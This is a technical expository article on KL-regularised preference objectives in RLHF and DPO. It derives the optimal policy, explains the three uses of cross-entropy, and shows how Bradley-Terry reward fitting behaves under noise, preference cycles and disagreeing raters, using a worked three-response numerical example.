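# KL-regularised preference objectives and cross-entropy losses in preference learning

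## Background: policies, preference data and three uses of cross-entropy

Preference learning trains a language model on comparisons. A person, or a second model standing in for one, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to write responses like the marked ones. This usually happens after the model has learned to predict text in general and then to imitate sample answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgments of quality are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, which is part of the appeal of preference learning.

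Developers can train a language model on such comparisons in two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first fit a reward model, which scores each response, and then train the language model to write high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving away from the model it started from. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The other method has a single stage, which minimises a cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classifiers, on the comparisons themselves. Its best-known form is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO).

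### Policies, references and pairs

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, each with a probability that depends on the prompt and on the tokens so far. The product of those probabilities is the probability of the whole response. A policy, written π(y | x), is the language model seen in this way: as a probability distribution over whole responses y to a prompt x. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. In logarithms the product becomes a sum over tokens,

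log π(y | x) = Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}),

and a program can compute it for any text in one pass through the model, whether or not the model wrote that text. Where only one prompt is in play, x drops out of the notation.

The reference policy, π_ref, is the fixed model that the KL penalty measures distance from. It is usually the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, and the trained policy starts as a copy of it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, says it carries fluency, instruction-following behaviour and a prior over reasonable responses. Developers who reuse a public dataset may not have the SFT model that generated its responses. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues train a substitute by maximising the likelihood of the preferred responses in the dataset.

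A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response the labeller preferred. In the standard procedure, the SFT model generates both responses. The label is a single bit, with no information about how much better the preferred response was or about any third response.

### From pairs to a trained policy

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks RLHF into three steps: train a model that can follow instructions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. In the last step, the policy repeatedly generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) updates the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable.

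Without a penalty, this loop tends to go wrong because the reward model only estimates what labellers like. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, says the KL penalty is used to discourage the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors. Rafailov and colleagues similarly say that the reward model is accurate only near a certain distribution of responses. They add that the penalty preserves variety, whereas pure reward maximisation could collapse onto one high-scoring answer. In typical code, the reward arrives once, at the end of the response, while the penalty applies to every token. The penalty is the difference between the token's log-probability under the policy and under the reference policy, multiplied by β, a positive coefficient chosen by the developer.

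DPO uses the same pairs but fits no separate reward model. For each pair, it computes the log-probability of both responses under the policy and under the reference policy. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability, relative to the reference, by a larger factor than the rejected one. Training does not sample from the policy. The loss also has no KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls the constraint implicit because it enters only through π_ref. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert groups DPO's many variants as "Direct Alignment Algorithms", though he says the name did not catch on much.

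### The Bradley-Terry model and a running example

Both routes need a rule that turns a difference in quality into the probability of a label. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. In its general form every item i has a strength s_i > 0, and a judge prefers i to j with probability s_i / (s_i + s_j). Writing the strength of a response as e^r(y), where r(y) is its reward, and dividing numerator and denominator by that strength gives

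P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function. It equals one half at zero and approaches one as the difference grows.

In this model, preference probabilities depend only on differences in reward. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves them unchanged, so preference data can determine the rewards for that prompt only up to an additive constant. The log-odds of a preference equal the reward difference, and these differences add, so the probabilities of preferring B to A and C to B determine the probability of preferring C to A. Real labels may not satisfy this constraint. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2025) calls the assumption unreasonable for data pooled across raters but, as is common practice, adopts it for most of its analysis.

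A small example, used throughout, has one prompt with only three possible responses.

| Response | Probability under π_ref | Reward r | −log π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 1.204 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.609 |

The reference policy gives its highest probability to the worst response, and its average reward is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7. Under Bradley-Terry, labellers prefer B over A and C over B with probability σ(1) = 0.731 each, and C over A with probability σ(2) = 0.881. So even though the rewards rank the responses consistently, about 12% of labels on the pair (A, C) favour A, and a large dataset will contain contradictory labels on every pair.

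### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Let p and q be two probability distributions over the same set of responses. With natural logarithms throughout, the definitions are

entropy: H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

cross-entropy: H(p, q) = −Σ p(y) log q(y)

KL divergence: KL(p || q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

The quantity −log q(y) is large when q gives y little probability. Cross-entropy is the average of this quantity over responses drawn from p, and entropy is the special case where q = p. The reference policy in the example has an entropy of 1.030, close to the maximum for three responses, log 3 = 1.099. Entropy measures the spread of a distribution, not the quality of its responses. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with random rewards, notes that low entropy means a model's continuations are predictable, but not necessarily correct. It also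 distinguishes the entropy of a whole response from that of the next token. Its training diagnostic averages token entropies, which gives a different number from the response-level entropy used here.

The three definitions fit together in one line. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so

KL(p || q) = Σ p(y) log p(y) − Σ p(y) log q(y) = H(p, q) − H(p).

KL divergence is never negative. For any z > 0, log z ≤ z − 1, with equality only at z = 1. Summing over the responses with p(y) > 0,

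−KL(p || q) = Σ p(y) log( q(y) / p(y) ) ≤ Σ p(y) ( q(y) / p(y) − 1 ) = Σ q(y) − 1 ≤ 0,

and KL(p || q) is zero only when p and q agree everywhere. A cross-entropy H(p, q) can therefore never fall below H(p).

It is not symmetric, though, and two outcomes are enough to see it. Take a fair coin, p = (0.5, 0.5), and a biased one, q = (0.9, 0.1). Then

KL(p || q) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) = 0.511,

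KL(q || p) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.368.

The two divergences differ because they weight the outcomes differently. Tails, where q has little probability, has a weight of one half in KL(p || q) but only one tenth in KL(q || p). As the biased coin's chance of tails shrinks to zero, KL(p || q) grows without limit, while KL(q || p) approaches log 2 ≈ 0.693.

For a trained policy π and a fixed distribution q, reverse KL means KL(π || q), an average over the policy's own samples, and forward KL means KL(q || π), an average over samples from the fixed distribution. The RLHF penalty is a reverse KL, and the objective reads

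maximise over π: E_{y∼π}[ r(y) ] − β KL(π || π_ref),

where E_{y∼π} stands for the average over responses that the policy samples. Its optimum over all policies is a reweighted copy of π_ref. *From Approximation to Emergence* draws one consequence of the direction: a policy with a finite penalty cannot give positive probability to a response that has probability zero under the reference. The names are not uniform in the literature. Lambert calls this penalty reverse KL, while *Probe with Participation Trophies* calls the same KL(π || π_ref), applied token by token, the forward KL. The order of the arguments is a safer guide than the adjective.

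### Three averages under one name

Papers on preference learning use "cross-entropy" for three quantities, all of them averages of a negative log-probability.

| Name | What training or the penalty averages | Source of the samples | Model that training changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label cross-entropy | −log of the modelled probability that the preferred response beats the rejected one | Labelled pairs in a dataset | The reward model in RLHF, the policy in DPO |
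| Response cross-entropy | −log π(y) | Responses in a dataset | The policy π |
| Reference cross-entropy | −log π_ref(y) | The policy's own responses | The policy π; π_ref stays fixed |

Label cross-entropy is defined over two outcomes, since either response can win the comparison. With the rewards in the example, the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313 for a label that puts B over A and −log 0.269 = 1.313 for the opposite label. Fitting a reward model means choosing parameters that minimise the average loss over the dataset. Lambert points out that the logarithm must be taken before averaging, because maximising the mean probability of the labels is a different problem from maximising their mean log-probability.

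Response cross-entropy is the loss of supervised fine-tuning. Suppose a dataset contains A, B and C in the proportions q = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), and training starts from the reference policy. The loss at the start is

H(q, π_ref) = 0.1 × 0.693 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.6 × 1.609 = 1.396.

Training can reduce the response cross-entropy to H(q) = 0.898, its value at π = q, and no further. The removable part, 0.498, is KL(q || π_ref). Since H(q) does not depend on the policy, minimising response cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising the forward KL from the data to the policy, and has the same gradients. Lambert uses this argument to derive supervised fine-tuning as forward-KL minimisation.

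Now suppose the policy itself is (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). Its reference cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is the same sum, 1.396, but training now changes the distribution that supplies the samples, while the probabilities inside the logarithm stay fixed. Minimising this quantity alone pushes the policy towards the reference policy's most likely response, A. A policy that always writes A reaches the lowest possible value, −log 0.5 = 0.693, but has no variety.

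The KL penalty contains a counterweight. By the identity above,

KL(π || π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π),

which for this policy is 1.396 − 0.898 = 0.498. Lowering the penalty rewards entropy as well as closeness to what the reference policy finds likely. Ordinary RLHF multiplies both halves by the same β, though nothing in the algebra prevents a developer from giving them separate coefficients.

Several of these terms can also occur in one training run, or even in one loss. Lambert describes a version of DPO that adds the length-normalised negative log-likelihood of the preferred response. That loss is a label cross-entropy plus a response cross-entropy. The response term serves to keep the preferred text probable in absolute terms, not just relative to the rejected text.

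### What "equivalent" could mean

Rafailov and colleagues claim that the objective of RLHF can be "optimized exactly with a simple binary cross-entropy objective". They mean the cross-entropy on labels, which averages over pairs in a fixed dataset. The KL-regularised objective averages rewards and log-ratios over responses that the policy samples as it trains. The two formulas differ, so "exactly" can't mean that they are identical.

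It could mean that the policy with the lowest DPO loss is also the best policy under the KL-regularised objective for the reward model fitted to the same data. A stronger claim would be that the two are the same loss function, equal at every policy up to a constant and a positive factor, so that they also agree on which of two imperfect policies is better. The coins illustrate the difference. As q varies, KL(p || q) and KL(q || p) both reach zero only at p = q, so they share an optimum, but their values for the same pair of coins were 0.511 and 0.368. If q is restricted so that it can never equal p, the best available q under one divergence may not be the best under the other.

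Swamy and colleagues describe RLHF as a forward-KL fit of a reward model to the preference labels, followed by a reverse-KL projection onto the available policies. They prove that this procedure reaches the same policy as training directly on the labels if reward models and policies cover the same set of reward functions, optimisation is exact, and the best policies lie within the available class. They also cite academic, industrial and open-source comparisons in which two-stage training with fresh samples outperforms purely offline losses. At least one of the theorem's assumptions, possibly exact optimisation, must therefore fail in those comparisons. Given a preference dataset, a policy class and a reference policy, do the two methods share an optimum, a loss function, or only a general similarity?

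## KL-regularised reward maximisation as matching a target distribution

In the second stage of RLHF, maximising a fixed reward function under a KL penalty is equivalent to minimising the policy's KL divergence to a target distribution π*. The equivalence is strong because, at every policy, the KL-penalised reward equals the negative KL divergence up to an additive constant and a positive factor.

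### The optimal policy

Fix a prompt, a reward r and a coefficient β > 0, and assume that π_ref gives every response positive probability. Written as a sum over responses, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ].

The bracket is the penalised reward of y. Suppose for now that π can be any distribution over responses, whether or not a neural network could represent it. The probabilities must sum to one, and a Lagrange multiplier λ takes care of that constraint. Setting the derivative of J(π) − λ(Σ π(y) − 1) with respect to π(y) to zero gives

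r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − β − λ = 0.

Neither β nor λ depends on y, so at the optimum every response has the same penalised reward. If C had a higher one than A, moving a little probability from A to C would raise J. Solving for π(y) and normalising gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ).

The normaliser Z, also called the partition function, is the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference policy.

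| Response | π_ref | exp(r) | π_ref × exp(r) | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.179 |
| B | 0.3 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.292 |
| C | 0.2 | 7.389 | 1.478 | 0.529 |
| Sum | 1 | | Z = 2.793 | 1 |

The penalised rewards are equal. For A it is 0 − log(0.179/0.5) = 1.027, and for C it is 2 − log(0.529/0.2) = 1.027.

Each prompt x has its own normaliser Z(x), and an unrestricted policy can be optimised separately for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves π* unchanged, because the same factor appears in the numerator and in Z(x) and cancels. Preference data do not determine this constant, but it has no effect on the target policy of the second stage.

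### The objective as a divergence from π*

Taking logarithms in the formula for π* and rearranging gives r(y) = β log( π*(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β log Z, a step that DPO reuses for a different purpose. Substituted into the objective, it makes π_ref cancel:

J(π) = Σ π(y) [ β log Z + β log( π*(y)/π_ref(y) ) − β log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ]

= β log Z − β Σ π(y) log( π(y)/π*(y) )

= β log Z − β KL(π || π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique maximiser and its value is J(π*) = β log Z. In the example, this value is log 2.793 = 1.027.

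Two KL divergences are easy to confuse here. The penalty, KL(π || π_ref), measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, while the divergence in the identity, KL(π || π*), measures how far it is from the optimum. Both are reverse KLs. Comparing four policies at β = 1 shows how differently they behave.

| Policy (A, B, C) | Average reward | KL(π \|\| π_ref) | J(π) | KL(π \|\| π*) |
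|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_ref = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.700 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.327 |
| π* = (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) | 1.350 | 0.323 | 1.027 | 0 |
| (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | 1.500 | 0.498 | 1.002 | 0.025 |
| Always C | 2.000 | 1.609 | 0.391 | 0.637 |

In every row the last two columns add up to log Z, apart from rounding. For the reference policy, the gap to the optimum is 1.027 − 0.700 = 0.327, and a direct calculation agrees:

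KL(π_ref || π*) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.179) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.292) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.529) = 0.327.

The distance from π* back to π_ref, 0.323, is close to this number only by coincidence. The policy that always outputs C has the highest average reward of the four but the lowest objective value, below even that of the untrained reference.

A developer can estimate KL(π || π_ref) from samples because both log-probabilities are available. Estimating KL(π || π*) also requires log Z, which is usually unknown. But log Z cancels when comparing two policies, so the developer can still tell which is closer to π*, though not how far either is from it. For example, if one policy scores 0.1 higher on J at β = 1, its divergence from π* is exactly 0.1 smaller.

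The identity holds for every policy, so even when the model cannot represent π*, the policy that maximises J among those it can represent is the one with the smallest reverse KL to π*. Swamy and colleagues prove this for β = 1 and call it a projection onto the policy class.

### How β shapes the target

For any two responses, the target multiplies the reference's odds by a factor that depends on the reward difference:

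π*(y) / π*(y′) = [ π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′) ] × exp( (r(y) − r(y′)) / β ).

C is two fifths as probable as A under the reference. At β = 1 the factor is e² ≈ 7.39, which makes C about three times as probable as A. At β = 0.1 the factor is e²⁰, about 485 million.

| β | π*(A) | π*(B) | π*(C) | Average reward under π* | KL(π* \|\| π_ref) | β log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.465 | 0.308 | 0.227 | 0.762 | 0.003 | 0.731 |
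| 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.350 | 0.323 | 1.027 |
| 0.1 | 0.000000005 | 0.00007 | 0.99993 | 2.000 | 1.609 | 1.839 |

As β grows, π* approaches the reference policy and β log Z falls towards the reference policy's average reward, 0.7. As β shrinks towards 0, π* concentrates on the best response and β log Z rises towards the maximum reward, 2. If B also had a reward of 2, π* would instead approach 60% B and 40% C, because responses with equal reward keep their reference odds at any β.

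Only the ratio r/β matters, so a value of β can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the rewards. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) normalised its reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's responses, and used β = 0.1 for one summarisation task and β = 0.03 for another. At β = 0.03, if one response's reward is one standard deviation higher than another's, its odds against the other are multiplied by e^(1/0.03), about 3 × 10¹⁴. The target distributions were therefore much more concentrated than "staying close to the reference" suggests.

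In other experiments they chose a KL distance and used a controller to adjust β until the policy reached it. The controller raised β by up to 2% per step when the measured KL(π || π_ref) was above the chosen value, and lowered β when it was below. They did this because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference. For a fixed reward and β, the optimal policy π* is unique, so if two runs end at different distances, at least one of them has not reached π*.

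### The Bayesian reading

The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, with a prior, a likelihood and a normaliser. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, take π_ref as the prior over responses and exp(r/β) as the evidence. Their derivation introduces a binary event, O, standing for optimality, with P(O | y) = exp(r(y)) at β = 1. A probability can't exceed one, so the rewards must not be positive. In the example, subtracting 2 from every reward meets this condition without changing π*. The likelihoods of A, B and C become 0.135, 0.368 and 1, and

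P(O) = 0.5 × 0.135 + 0.3 × 0.368 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.378.

Bayes' rule then gives C a posterior probability of 0.2 / 0.378 = 0.529, as before. With the shifted rewards, J(π) never exceeds log P(O) = −0.973 and reaches it only at π*. This makes J(π) an evidence lower bound, and finding the distribution that maximises it is variational inference.

This reading justifies the penalty even when the reward model has no errors. Korbak and colleagues stress that, without the penalty, the policy would collapse onto one high-scoring answer even with perfect exploration and a reward that captured human preferences exactly. With the penalty, the goal becomes a distribution over responses. This reading also separates choosing a target from approximating it, and a developer can fail at either. They could choose a different target, for instance the reference policy with every response containing a curse word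 removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled.

But the evidence in this update is stipulated, since nobody observes the event O. Labellers provide preferences, which have already been used to fit r. Exponentiating the reward is one modelling choice among several, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. In ordinary Bayesian inference the likelihood also determines how strongly the data count, whereas here the developer sets that strength through β. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which adopts the same reading, describes the update as modest under a strong penalty and likens the opposite extreme to treating the observation as absolute truth. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

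Whether the penalty preserves the original model's fluency and variety, as they also claim, depends on β. At β = 0.1, the example's posterior is still a valid posterior, but it assigns C a probability of 99.99%.

The identity alone does not support their larger conclusion that reinforcement learning may be the wrong framework for training language models. Since J(π) and −KL(π || π*) rank all policies identically, no result obtained with this objective could favour one description over the other. They therefore argue from other methods. They say that reward maximisation without a KL term degenerates, while Generative Distributional Control, which minimises a forward KL and is not equivalent to reward maximisation, performs comparably to KL-regularised training. This is reasonable evidence that matching a distribution can work without reinforcement learning. It doesn't show that the reward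 contributes little, because π* differs from π_ref only because of the reward.

A formula for the optimum does not describe the path towards it. Korbak and colleagues cite, but do not explain, an observation by Bai and co-workers that average reward grows roughly linearly with the square root of KL(π || π_ref) during training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the policy reaches a chosen KL distance. It cites a finding that the penalty gave higher reward under the learned reward model at a given distance, but no higher true reward. A policy stopped in this way need not be near any particular posterior.

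### Why the policy supplies the samples

Training is still useful when the formula for π* is known. A program can compute π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) for a given response with one pass through each model. However, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) point out in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* that such a target can score samples but cannot directly produce them, because it isn't expressed as a sequence of next-token probabilities (it has no autoregressive form). Computing Z exactly is also infeasible, because it requires a sum over every possible response. The style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues used continuations of 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about 10¹¹³ sequences for each prompt.

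The next-token probabilities of π* do exist, but each of them involves an average over everything that could follow:

π*(next token | text so far) = π_ref(next token | text so far) × E[ exp(r/β) | text so far and next token ] / E[ exp(r/β) | text so far ],

where the reference policy writes the continuations in both averages. Suppose that A and B begin with the same token and C with another. The reference gives the first token a probability of 0.8. Averaged over A and B, exp(r) is 1.644 at β = 1, so the target probability of that token is 0.8 × 1.644 / 2.793 = 0.471. The calculation takes a moment with three responses, but for a real prompt every token would require a fresh average over an enormous number of continuations.

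Rejection sampling avoids these averages. It draws a response from the reference policy and accepts it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. Otherwise, it draws again. Accepted responses follow π* exactly. In the example at β = 1, 38% of draws are accepted. In general, the expected number of draws per accepted response is the largest value of π*(y)/π_ref(y), which is at least exp(KL(π* || π_ref)). Ziegler and colleagues set a KL of 10 nats for the policy in their sentiment task (a nat is the unit of KL under natural logarithms). A target that far from the reference requires at least 22,000 draws on average per accepted response.

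Approximate samplers do better. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) sample from an estimate of π* for language-model agents whose parameters they cannot change. They run several attempts at a task in parallel, train a second model to predict the remaining reward, and periodically drop weak attempts and duplicate promising ones. If they used exact exponential averages of future reward instead of predictions, the sampling distribution would converge to π* as the number of attempts grows. On three agent benchmarks, the method beat prompting and, with enough computation at test time, Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm that updates parameters. These results are only indirect evidence of accurate sampling. Hwang and colleagues accept some bias by training the predictor on ordinary future reward instead of the exponential average, and they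 may keep only the best attempt, which is not a draw from π*.

RLHF instead trains a policy that can write responses by itself. The reverse KL suits this plan because it averages over π, which a program can sample, while a forward KL would average over π*. The gradient of the objective is

∇J(π) = E_{y∼π}[ ( r(y) − β log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ) ∇ log π(y) ].

By the identity, the bracket equals β log Z − β log( π(y)/π*(y) ). The constant β log Z contributes nothing to the expected gradient, because ∇ log π(y) averages to zero over the policy's own samples. Updates can therefore move the policy towards π* without requiring its normaliser, Z.

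The drawback is that the training data must change with the policy. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, notes that the penalised reward itself depends on the policy's parameters, unlike the reward in a standard reinforcement learning problem. A response's penalised reward falls as the policy becomes more likely to produce it. Sampling also limits what the policy can learn in a given time. If a response has a probability of one in a billion under the policy, a run of two million samples will almost certainly not include it, however much probability π* gives it.

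Ziegler and colleagues measured how close training came to the optimum in one controlled case. They trained a 124-million-parameter model with a sentiment classifier as the known reward, and estimated the reward of π* by drawing many continuations from the starting model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million training continuations, the number used in their main experiments, the PPO policies still fell well short of the best reward for their KL distance. More training closed most of the gap. At larger distances from the starting model, the reweighting required too much computation, so they could not estimate the optimum there.

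## Cross-entropy on preference labels and what it estimates

The second stage of RLHF takes a reward function as given. The first stage has to estimate one from labels, usually by minimising the log loss of the Bradley-Terry model. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, write the log-likelihood with both possible labels in it. With the sign reversed, the loss on one comparison of y and y′ is

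ℓ = −w log σ(r(y) − r(y′)) − (1 − w) log σ(r(y′) − r(y)),

where w is 1 if the rater preferred y and 0 if the rater preferred y′.

### Label entropy plus a divergence

Suppose that raters prefer y to y′ with probability p*, and that a reward function r predicts p_r = σ(r(y) − r(y′)). Over a large number of labels for this pair, the average loss approaches

−p* log p_r − (1 − p*) log(1 − p_r) = H(p*) + KL(p* || p_r).

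Both terms on the right concern a distribution over two outcomes, "y wins" and "y′ wins". The entropy H(p*) depends only on the raters, so no reward function can reduce it. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves that for choices among any number of responses, a candidate reward's expected loss likewise exceeds the true reward's by the KL divergence between their choice probabilities.

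In the running example, with equal numbers of labels for the three pairs, four candidate rewards compare as follows.

| Candidate reward (A, B, C) | Average loss | Label entropy | Average KL(p* \|\| p_r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 2) | 0.510 | 0.510 | 0 |
| (10, 11, 12) | 0.510 | 0.510 | 0 |
| (0, 2, 4) | 0.608 | 0.510 | 0.098 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.693 | 0.510 | 0.183 |

Minimising the label loss is therefore a forward-KL projection, as Swamy and colleagues describe it, but the distributions involved are over labels, whereas in supervised fine-tuning they are over whole responses. How often a response appears in the dataset affects only the weight of the pairs that contain it, so C can appear in very few comparisons and still receive the highest reward.

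### What the labels determine

The divergence for a pair is zero only if p_r = p*, which means

r(y) − r(y′) = log( p* / (1 − p*) ).

Under Bradley-Terry, the labels therefore determine the reward difference between any two responses connected by a chain of comparisons, leaving only a constant for each prompt undetermined. Kang removes this constant by centring the reward, which means subtracting its average under the reference policy. For example, (0, 1, 2) becomes (−0.7, 0.3, 1.3). He then assumes that rewards are continuous and come from a compact class, and that pairs are sampled from the reference policy. Under these assumptions, he proves that any centred reward with the same expected loss as the true one agrees with it on every response in the reference policy's support.

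Disagreement among raters sets the scale of the rewards. The less they disagree, the larger the fitted differences. If the labels never disagree, the log-odds are infinite and no finite reward minimises the loss. Xiong and colleagues assume true rewards between 0 and 1, which, taken literally, means that no response wins more than σ(1), or 73%, of its comparisons with any other.

The target policy depends on r/β, so label noise affects it through the fitted rewards. Suppose a fifth of the labels in the example come from people clicking at random. The share of labels favouring B over A falls from 0.731 to 0.685, and the share favouring C over A falls from 0.881 to 0.805. The best-fitting rewards shrink to about (0, 0.74, 1.47), and at β = 1 the target probability of C drops from 0.529 to 0.436, even though the careful raters' preferences haven't changed. The fit is also no longer exact, because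 the log-odds for (A, B) and (B, C) are 0.776 each, which sum to 1.552, but the log-odds for (A, C) are 1.415.

Finite datasets add sampling error. With 100 labels on (A, B), the standard error of the estimated difference is about 0.23. The true difference is 1, so the estimated order is almost certainly right, but at β = 0.1 an error of 0.23 changes the target odds almost tenfold. Kang's main theorems concern this gap between finding the best response and recovering the full target policy. The expected loss of reward from picking the top-scoring response falls exponentially with the number of comparisons if the best response always leads by at least some fixed margin, the true reward lies in the fitted class and optimisation is exact. Existing bounds for the KL-regularised policy shrink only in inverse proportion to the number of comparisons. In a simulation with six responses and up to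 1,000 comparisons, an exponential curve fitted the decline better than an inverse one (R² of 0.875 against 0.656 on a log scale), though Kang notes that the simulation did not meet all the theorem's conditions.

A nearly minimal loss doesn't guarantee a correct ranking when the reward model is restricted. Suppose a network can separate the rewards of two near-synonymous responses by at most 0.01, and every rater prefers the same one. The lowest loss it can reach is −log σ(0.01) = 0.688, while a flat reward, which doesn't rank the pair, has a loss of 0.693. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) use this construction to prove that, for a broad family of model classes, a small excess logistic loss doesn't imply any general bound on ranking errors. This is a worst case in which all the data is on one such pair, and an exact minimiser would still rank that pair correctly.

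### The gradient and the balance of win rates

The derivative of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z). Applying this to both terms of the loss gives

∇ℓ = (p_r − w) ( ∇r(y) − ∇r(y′) ),

and averaging over labels replaces w with p*. The first factor is the error in the predicted preference. The second is the difference between the gradients of the two scores, so a descent step widens or narrows the gap between them. With a flat reward, the prediction for C over A is 0.5 and the true frequency is 0.881, so the average step widens the gap with a weight of 0.381. When the gap reaches 2, individual labels still produce updates. A label for C pushes with weight 0.119 and a label for A pushes the other way with weight 0.881, but labels for C arrive often enough to balance the two.

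Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, add up these gradients over all the opponents of a response. Write P(y ≻ y′) for the probability that a rater prefers y to y′, and let both responses in each pair be independent draws from a distribution q. If the reward of each response can vary freely, setting the gradient to zero gives

Σ_{y′} q(y′) σ( r(y) − r(y′) ) = Σ_{y′} q(y′) P(y ≻ y′) for every y.

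The right side, written P(y ≻ q), is the response's average win rate against the responses in the dataset. The left side is the average win rate that the reward predicts. The fit matches these averages but not necessarily every pair, because there are usually more pairs than independent reward differences. Ten responses, for example, form 45 pairs but have only nine independent reward differences. If the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, matching the averages also matches the pairs. Otherwise, errors on individual pairs remain and cancel in the averages.

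### A cycle with no reward behind it

Munos and colleagues give an example in which no reward function can fit the labels. Applied to the three responses here, it replaces the earlier rewards with three equally common raters:

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | A | B | C |

Each rater ranks A, B and C consistently, but two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A reward function that matched these proportions would need r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) each to equal log 2 ≈ 0.693, for a total of 2.079. The three differences always sum to zero, because each reward is added once and subtracted once, so no reward function can match all three proportions.

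The label loss still has a minimum. Suppose that raters agree two to one on every comparison and that each pair is equally common in the dataset. Relabelling A as B, B as C and C as A leaves the loss unchanged. Because the loss is convex and its minimiser is unique up to a constant, the same relabelling must leave the minimiser unchanged, so all three rewards are equal. The minimum loss is log 2 = 0.693, of which 0.637 is label entropy and 0.057 is a divergence that no reward can remove. With equal rewards, π* equals π_ref at every β, so training leaves the policy where it started.

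The flat reward depends on the even mix of pairs. If both responses instead come from the reference policy, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the average win rates are 0.517 for A, 0.450 for B and 0.533 for C. The best-fitting rewards become roughly 0, −0.27 and 0.07. C now has the highest reward because it beats A, the most common opponent. Munos and colleagues prove that whenever Bradley-Terry cannot reproduce the preferences exactly, the fitted reward depends on the distribution that generated the pairs. More labels from the same distribution don't remove the dependence. In repeated rounds of RLHF, where each new policy generates the next dataset, the fitted reward can therefore change even if the raters' preferences stay the same.

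### How the fit combines raters who disagree

Pooling has other effects besides cycles. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study "hidden context", which is anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the criterion in the instructions. They prove that the fitted reward ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against all the options. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly and a reward model that can represent any function. It also adds a small penalty on squared rewards to guarantee that a minimum exists. Without that penalty, the result follows from the balance condition above. When q is uniform, the right side of that condition is the Borda count and the left side increases with r(y), so responses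 with higher counts have higher rewards.

The Borda order can contradict a direct majority. Suppose that three raters rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C. But B wins all its comparisons with C, which brings its average win rate to 70%, against 60% for A. The fitted rewards are about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C, so a policy with a small β would mostly write B. If the dataset contained only A and B, A would lead by log 1.5 ≈ 0.41, so including C reverses their order.

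Raters can also benefit from labelling strategically under Borda count. In this example, the three raters who like A best could pretend to prefer C to B. The averages would then be 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C, so A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point to this known weakness of Borda count as a vulnerability of RLHF.

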